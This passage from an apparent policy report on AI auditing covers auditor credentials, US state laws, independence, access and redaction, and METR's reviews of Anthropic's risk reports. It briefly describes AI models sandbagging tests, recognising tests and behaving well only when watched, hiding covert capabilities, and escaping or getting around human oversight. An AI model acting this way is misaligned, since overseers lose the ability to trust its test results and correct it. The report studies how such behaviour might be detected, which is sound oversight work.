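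The interviewees generally supported certification and accreditation but disagreed about who should provide them. Some worried that certification would not make auditors' work consistent enough to be more effective. The interviewees also had mixed feelings about standards, which give auditors a clear scope but can narrow what they look at. They expected regulation and market pressure to drive professionalisation. According to the report, governments were moving towards deregulation at the time, which made market pressure seem more dependable than regulation.

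Fifteen interviews are enough to show that these disagreements exist, but too few to show how common they are. Many of the interviewees work in the field and would benefit if it gained status, so their support for a profession is weak evidence that buyers need one. Their doubts about certificates are more persuasive, because people who might sell or hold certificates have little reason to understate their value.

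### What a credible association would do

Partnership on AI says a professional association should earn trust by publishing its ethical standards and membership criteria, vetting applicants, and keeping a public list of members. The association should also have channels for complaints and whistleblowers, investigate alleged violations, and remove members when necessary. Partnership on AI wants whoever oversees the profession to reassess members' competence regularly, require continuing training, and publish the results of disciplinary cases. Members should carry professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims for client losses caused by bad professional work, if insurers are ready to offer it.

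Partnership on AI also suggests that associations consider standard terms in their member agreements that give overseers access to client information. Suppose the pharmacy chain complains that the auditor passed the chatbot without reading any of its answers. The association can judge the complaint only if it can see the auditor's working papers, which probably contain the chatbot company's confidential data. Without such terms, an association might rarely be able to prove that anyone had broken its disciplinary code, however strict.

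The accountancy institutes come closest to meeting these tests. Bodies such as ICAEW admit members after exams and supervised work experience, and can expel them after disciplinary proceedings. In the United States, the AICPA can expel members, while state boards issue and can revoke licences. The exams mainly cover accounting, tax, law and financial audit, so a chartered accountant has shown that they understand evidence and independence, but not that they can test a language model.

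ISACA, an international association whose members mostly work in IT audit, security and risk, offers a credential more relevant to AI auditing, the Advanced in AI Audit certificate. It requires an exam and is open only to people who already hold ISACA's main IT audit qualification or a comparable one. People can join ISACA without passing an exam, so the certificate matters to a buyer, not membership. ISACA can investigate and discipline members and certificate holders who break its code of ethics.

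The IAPP, which began as an association for privacy professionals, also separates membership from certification. Anyone can pay to join, but its certificate in AI governance requires an exam. The IAPP can withdraw a certificate for misconduct. The exam is for people who manage AI risks, many of them inside the companies that auditors would examine. The UK roadmap therefore lists the certificate among schemes that may provide some of the skills an auditor needs.

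ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors deal with AI audits more directly. ForHumanity trains and examines people to audit against the rules it writes. This settles what the exam covers, but it ties the credential to one organisation's criteria. The association brings together people who already do AI audits, and it has taken part in lawmaking. The audit firm BABL AI says its head, Shea Brown, testified in support of California's auditor registration bill at a 2025 committee hearing and also attended as a representative of the association. It is less clear how either organisation would investigate a complaint and remove an auditor.

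The bodies with the strongest disciplinary powers therefore test AI skills least, while those closest to AI auditing have the shortest record of disciplining people. In June 2026 techUK still described the field as having "no professional body to set and uphold standards". That slightly understates ISACA's role, but no association can stop a bad AI auditor from working.

### California's designation scheme

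On 9 September 2026, California passed two laws on the subject. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. Its text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The state's Government Operations Agency has to decide by 1 January 2028 what applicants must submit, what criteria they must meet and how it will suspend or remove an IVO. The law sets no deadline for naming the first IVO. In writing the criteria, the agency has to consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies reasonable market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

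The agency must consider several grounds for suspending or removing an IVO, including false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Each IVO must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding, although it can redact trade secrets. To help set the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

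The law states expressly that no company has to use an IVO and that failing to comply with a standard under the scheme does not by itself create liability. Earlier versions of the bill went further. The mid-2025 version would have had the attorney general certify the assessors, as Groves and colleagues describe. It also offered developers some protection from lawsuits. A later version would have set up a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators removed the commission in August 2026. When someone sues over harm, the law now makes an audit only relevant, not conclusive, evidence.

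SB 813 leaves the agency to decide how to recognise expertise in a field that has no agreed exam. The agency could require accreditation or a credential such as ISACA's, since the law requires it to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. It could also accept any applicant that plausibly describes its methods.

### California's register

From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have imposed this requirement two years sooner.

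A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor would have to register to check whether a frontier AI developer has the controls that California's transparency law requires. A pharmacy chain that commissions a voluntary test of a chatbot's accuracy could probably still hire anyone, unless some California law requires the controls being tested. The law therefore does not protect the title of AI auditor as other laws protect the title of doctor.

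Registration is easy. The auditor pays an annual fee and provides contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that lists the standards the auditor uses and explains why its methods deserve trust. There is no exam or minimum experience requirement. The auditor must use staff who collectively have the necessary skills, but nobody checks this before registration. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few such standards exist for the behaviour of AI systems.

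The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor cannot audit its own work, so a firm that designed a company's bias tests cannot later certify them. It also cannot assign an audit to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role in the subject matter as an employee of the client. Auditors cannot look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit ended. The final law drops that rule, so an auditor can start work for the client a month after signing a favourable report, provided the two did not discuss the job during the audit.

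The audit report must describe the audit's scope, its results, the evidence for them and any important gaps in what the auditor could see. Auditors must keep their records for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms cannot retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Because an auditor must register to sell covered audits, removal would end that part of its business. No professional association for AI auditors has a comparable power.

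Licensed accountants have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements on reports and independence if they follow California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

This makes sense where the two sets of rules overlap, because an accountant should not have to follow two slightly different definitions of independence. It is harder to defend when it comes to competence. The AICPA's code requires accountants to be competent in the work they accept, but a board that mostly deals with financial accounts may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested a language model properly.

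### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut goes further than California in asking IVOs to define what they check. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Companies take part voluntarily, and a verified company may be able to use the result as evidence in some private lawsuits.

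To apply, an organisation has to say which harms its programme is meant to prevent, what level of each risk is acceptable, how it will measure that risk, and what target the measurements should meet. An applicant that wanted to verify medical chatbots might propose no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000, measured each month on a sample of real conversations. Most standards that auditors use today contain no such figure.

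Under the act, the state names broad aims, such as preventing personal injury and harm to privacy, but each IVO applicant proposes the acceptable level of risk, and the department approves or rejects the application. This gives IVOs a larger role than Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for them, suggests when it says the state sets the safety goals and IVOs develop the technical criteria. If two IVOs won approval with different limits for the same kind of chatbot, a company could choose the less strict one. The department can prevent this by comparing applications, but that requires technical staff, and the act funds the pilot only "within available appropriations".

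Connecticut's commissioner can also revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. California's list of grounds for revocation does not mention harm. An IVO in Connecticut therefore has more reason to worry that a model it verifies will cause harm, as long as someone can trace the harm to its methods.

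The pilot may not produce much evidence before the department has to evaluate it, by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. In that time the department must take applications and approve IVOs, the IVOs must find willing companies, and the companies must use their verified models long enough for problems to appear. If approvals take six months and the first verifications another three, the evaluation will cover about six months of results.

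Virginia considered a licensing system for IVOs but passed a law requiring only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have given the state's chief information officer duties in licensing IVOs. The law that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, instead required a joint commission of legislators to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what standards are available, what other states are doing and how much a scheme would cost. It had to consider licensing only if it decided to recommend a framework. Connecticut left similar questions to an evaluation after its scheme has begun.

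### Whether state schemes are premature

Two weeks before SB 813 became law, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a software industry group, argued in a letter that California was acting too soon. It said the state was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should check. California, unlike Illinois, has no general requirement for AI companies to be audited. The group also warned that designating auditors could favour some testing methods before anyone knows which work best, and that a separate Californian scheme could diverge from international standards.

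Its most specific criticism is that SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation, or independently validated methods. Customers and courts may still treat designation as a mark of quality. Under the law, designation is not a state endorsement of any AI system, but an IVO is defined as an auditor that has "demonstrated expertise", so designation does endorse the auditor.

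The Business Software Alliance represents companies that AI auditors might examine, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as EY, which sells assurance. The alliance's letter proposes that companies making high-risk AI run risk management programmes and assess the effects of their own systems. These first-party checks are useful, but a buyer who does not trust the vendor will not find them much more convincing than the vendor's own test results.

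Supporters of state schemes mostly respond by comparing AI auditing with accounting. The sponsor of AB 1405 argued that independent audits can do for AI what financial audits did for transparency in capital markets, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Fathom adds that governments lack the technical knowledge to check AI themselves, and that approved private experts can update their methods faster than legislatures can amend laws. The accounting comparison is only partly convincing, because AI auditors lack the detailed criteria that financial auditors have. The point about speed is stronger, especially if a state can remove IVOs whose methods become outdated.

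A state also has a practical reason to start vetting auditors before it requires audits. Otherwise, companies will have to hire whoever is available when the requirement takes effect. Writing criteria, taking applications and training staff take years. SB 813 gives the agency until 2028, more than two years after the UK called a regulated profession premature. By then the UK consortium should have finished its skills framework, and the agency could borrow from it.

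The industry's objection is therefore better as advice on writing the criteria than as an argument against having a scheme. The agency can address much of it by requiring IVOs to be accredited where a suitable accreditation program exists, and to provide evidence of past work where none does. If the agency instead relies on IVOs' descriptions of themselves, the industry's concern about quality will have been justified.

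AB 1405 is less exposed to this criticism, because the state registers auditors without judging their methods. Buyers may not realise this, because auditors must show their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, while the statement that registration is not an endorsement only has to appear on the agency's website.

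## Independence and access: what an outside auditor can find out

Even a fully credentialed auditor can give a worthless opinion if the client influences the result or withholds important evidence. Auditors therefore need both independence from the client and access to the evidence. A company can usually revoke the access it grants, which can also compromise the auditor's independence.

### Three kinds of independence

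An auditor has financial independence if it gains nothing from a favourable result. It has freedom to examine if it chooses which systems, records and staff to examine, and freedom to publish if the client cannot suppress or soften the findings. A university laboratory that takes no money from an AI company is financially independent, but it has little freedom to examine if it can only test the public version of the product. A consultancy might see everything inside the same company but have a contract that lets the client block the report.

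Most commercial auditors fail a strict test of financial independence, because the companies they audit pay them. How much this matters depends partly on the size of the fee relative to the auditor's revenue. An audit firm with revenue of £2 million a year can afford to lose a £50,000 contract with the pharmacy chatbot company. If the contract is worth £800,000, losing it could force the firm to dismiss staff. California bans its designated auditors from charging fees that depend on the audit's result, but this does not remove the pressure to keep a large client.

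*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to clients, and that standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the more demanding audits.

An evaluator that takes no payment from a company can still need its goodwill. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of models, which is worth money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works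 from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR's staff also know that Anthropic can end their access if it dislikes what they write.

METR's published work is more critical than one would expect from this account. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and it concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

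METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in two later reviews, while criticising parts of the case for it. An honest evaluator would do this if the risks really were low, and so would one that felt free to criticise the evidence but not to tell its host that a model was dangerous. Readers cannot tell from the published reviews which description fits METR. A contract guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes, would make it easier to dismiss the suspicion that the evaluator held back.

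A firm that sells both AI tools and AI audits has a different conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also names the consultancy Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help them adopt Claude. Accenture can meet the rule on equity and still have reason to worry that a damning report on Claude would make its services harder to sell.

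Many British assurance firms also develop AI. These firms often separate their auditors from their sales staff, which protects individual auditors from some pressure, but the same senior managers still benefit from both businesses. A stricter rule would let a firm sell tools or audits to a given client, but not both. That rule would exclude some of the people who know best how these systems fail, which is a drawback while skilled auditors are scarce. A similar conflict arises when one firm supplies the standard, the audit and the insurance policy.

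### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluters

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting plants to commission an audit from a private firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

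The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technicians then visited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

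Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the main problem was the firms' incentives.

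The experiment is persuasive evidence for the package as a whole but weaker evidence for each part. An AI regulator that copied only the central payment pool, without the repeat measurements, might get a much smaller improvement.

An auditor in Gujarat who reported illegal emissions risked losing the client, and an AI auditor who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice runs the same risk. Repeat measurements could also work for AI, at least for tests, because a second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. The second team would find it harder to check the auditor's judgement that a company's safety staff have enough authority.

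Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because many laboratories can measure soot but few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. If there were only three candidates and two had ties to the developer, choosing one at random would not achieve much. Gujarat also had a numerical limit, so everyone agreed on what a false report was, whereas AI auditors often have no such limit to apply.

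The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an honest report because it went to a regulator that could fine or close them. An AI company that volunteers for an audit may face no penalty for a bad result. Changing how auditors are chosen and paid could make AI audits more honest without making AI systems safer, unless a regulator, insurer or customer acts on the reports.

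### The breast implants behind a valid certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants that it had secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Surgeons put them into roughly 300,000 or more women worldwide. PIP had paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, and TÜV Rheinland had approved it. PIP needed that approval to sell implants in the EU. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in 2010.

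According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, but never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The advance notice gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

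The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to investigate once they had evidence of a problem. French courts have since found TÜV Rheinland negligent, while the company maintains that PIP deceived it. The EU now requires certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits.

PIP's payments may have made TÜV Rheinland less curious, but the case does not prove it. A certifier paid by the state could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and checked only what PIP chose to show it. The Gujarat reforms addressed auditors' financial incentives and would not by themselves have exposed PIP, but the freedom to visit unannounced and choose what to inspect might have.

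An AI company could deceive an auditor in a similar way, for example by giving the auditor a more cautious model than the one customers use. Unlike silicone, a model can change within minutes, and the company can change it back after the audit. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the model it tests is the one customers use.

### Levels of assurance for frontier AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues try to specify how much access such checks require. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR and the AI Underwriting Company, which would both benefit from demand for audits. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of frontier developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. A "frontier" system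 is a general-purpose one no more than a year behind the best. Under this definition, auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

The definition covers whole companies because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still be wrong about its developer, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a company may run a well-protected public chatbot while its own engineers use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. It may change a safety filter the day after the audit, or store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief could copy them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

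The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at a higher level sees more and takes less on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper states.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system from the outside, plus a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
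| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff, over several months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Everything relevant, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
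| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, apart from unknown flaws in the verification technology | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly sends prompts to the system and studies the answers. The auditor may also see the model's written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. After three weeks, the auditor might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can find a dangerous ability that shows up in ordinary tests, or a large gap between a company's policy and its documents. It will probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and it will miss anything the company deliberately hides.

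At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and compares release decisions with the written policy. It looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. It also builds a statistical signature of the model it examined and checks whether the deployed model matches. This check would expose a company that gave the auditor a safer version than its customers get, but it would miss a second model that the company never mentioned, because the auditor still relies on the company for the list of systems.

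At AAL-3 the auditor can examine any system or decision as it happens, and an oversight body reads the full report and can inspect the audit itself. The auditor should be able to say that the company has not carried out a large training run in secret. One way to check is to account for the use of its computer chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its logs account for 70 million. The other 2 million may be idle time or repairs, or may have gone to a hidden project. The calculation is also reliable only if the developer has declared all its chips and nobody has edited the logs.

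AAL-4 is for readers who think the company would cheat if it could. The paper suggests AAL-4 could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Several audit teams would work separately, inspect buildings at short notice, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

When the paper appeared in January 2026, neither of the top levels was technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors lacked reliable cryptographic proof of which data and computing power had produced a model, and they could not confirm from the hardware alone what a large cluster of chips was doing. Even an auditor with a full copy of a model needs better methods to work out why it behaves as it does. The forecasts for 2027 depended on large investments starting soon, so they are best read as targets.

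The paper also calls for a programme to accredit frontier AI auditors, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. AAL-2 already calls for accredited auditors, so without the programme an audit might have the access required for that level but nobody formally qualified to sign it.

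### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows what an outsider can conclude with much less access than AAL-3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, covered catastrophic risks from its models and included a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argued that harm from known misalignment would be low, that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage from most remaining problems.

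Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included passages missing from the public version, and did not use the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Under their contract, Anthropic could redact or veto the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, without changing its conclusions.

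METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. This makes the finding less reassuring than "low" suggests, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but a more capable replacement may not be. The finding was already three months old when METR published it.

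METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models had stronger covert capabilities, or recognised tests more often, than it believed. A model that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being tested. METR could not resolve such doubts by reading a report from the company that had run the tests.

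METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A review based only on public documents would have missed this, so even modest access was worth having.

This was at most an AAL-1 audit as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the levels, because METR relied heavily on the company's account. The paper counts an earlier METR review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first audits at that level. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for that review, along with other material. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that were left out of the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

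Anthropic has since offered METR far more access, and six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This could meet the access requirements for AAL-2. Six people cannot watch everything at a company with thousands of employees, as Gyges points out, so they will have to choose well what to look at. METR's freedom to make that choice therefore matters more than its ability to open every file.

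METR published its first high-access work three weeks after the announcement, this time on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The distinction between current risk and an early warning is useful to a regulator, who would want to act before the risk becomes high.

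### What secrecy costs the reader

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. A description of a weak safeguard can help an attacker get past it, and details of how a company trains its models can help a competitor. Attackers can also steal secrets from auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses.

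A company can reduce this danger by letting auditors read its most sensitive files only on its premises and machines, or by showing them to two members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. If auditors use the company's machines, though, the company may be able to see which files they open. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which is harder if the company's own model wrote it.

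The company can also limit what the auditor publishes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under METR's current terms. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may tell readers that it has done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

The effect of such terms varies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what the text noted. By contrast, METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential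 information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The table shows readers how much they are missing, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to combine it. Redaction hinders readers most when the auditor's judgement is this uncertain, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

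A company can also mislead readers with a true sentence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in August, in a public and a private report, about how much AI had accelerated its research. In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone with only the public report could reasonably have imagined 1.3. METR's access let it correct that impression without publishing the underlying data.

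Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private access is a poor foundation for a field with so few settled methods, because safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure the danger. Financial auditors can keep a client's ledgers private partly because other accountants already know how to audit a ledger. If METR invents a way to measure the acceleration of research and Anthropic redacts the details, other auditors can neither copy the method nor find its mistakes.

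Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the evidence has to stay private, so they would give the full report only to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This protects secrets while letting someone outside the audit team check the team's reasoning. It does not help other researchers, but they could be given the test methods even when the results are secret. A company could also agree in advance to release redacted passages after a fixed time, such as a year, when many of them will be of little use to competitors.

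## Laws that require AI audits

The most direct way to create demand for audits is to require them by law. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, and Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessment of some high-risk systems but lets most providers assess their own.

### The argument for a mandate

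The argument for requiring audits by law begins with the claim that too few companies buy them voluntarily. A developer pays the whole cost of an audit, while much of the benefit goes to the public. An audit can also hurt the company that buys it, so companies with the most to hide have the least reason to commission one. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" because they expose unresolved risks and gaps between a company's policies and its practice.

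A legal duty to be audited makes demand for audits steady. An audit firm can afford to hire a specialist in biological weapons or model security only if it expects to have work for that person next year. If the law required annual audits, the firm could expect that work, and the fees would pay for training and better methods.

Some outside checks are voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, but Anthropic's rivals don't have to do the same. A legal mandate would matter most for companies that would never volunteer for such checks.

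There may be too few skilled auditors in time for the required audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects that few candidates for the Illinois audits will initially have both audit experience and AI safety expertise. Three technology trade groups opposed the Illinois bill as premature for similar reasons. In response, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) argues that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage expertise and standards to develop.

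That reply depends on how much work the law creates. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate-assurance audit of a frontier developer at about $1 million or more. If ten developers each bought one audit a year at $1 million, auditors would earn $10 million annually, enough to employ perhaps 40 specialists at $250,000 each. That could support a few expert teams, but hardly a profession. Laws on common business uses of AI, such as hiring, could bring in far more clients.

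People who work on assurance are divided about relying on legislation. In a poll at a Partnership on AI workshop, 46% of 76 respondents chose it as a promising lever. However, the workshop's attendees are not a representative sample of the companies that would have to buy audits.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

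The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish this figure, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to stop using the tool. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks good employees.

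Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 notices telling candidates about a tool and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 may still have complied with the law. Some probably used no automated tool, and others could decide that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters see the score next to a CV and interview notes can conclude that the score carries no more weight than the rest, and skip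 the audit without having to explain the decision to anyone.

Employers also have a reason to interpret the law this way, because a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The city did little to test employers' decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff sent 75% of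 them to the wrong place.

A complaint system was unlikely to work well because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software caused the rejection. Local Law 144 is good evidence that a mandate won't create much demand for audits if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and nobody checks, though it is weak evidence against mandates in general.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The enrolled text requires an audit only of large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The company that sells the pharmacy chatbot would be exempt, but the developer of its language model might not be.

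The act concerns *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes smaller harms, such as wrong advice that puts one customer in hospital.

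Each large developer must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. It must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models that might get around human oversight inside the company.

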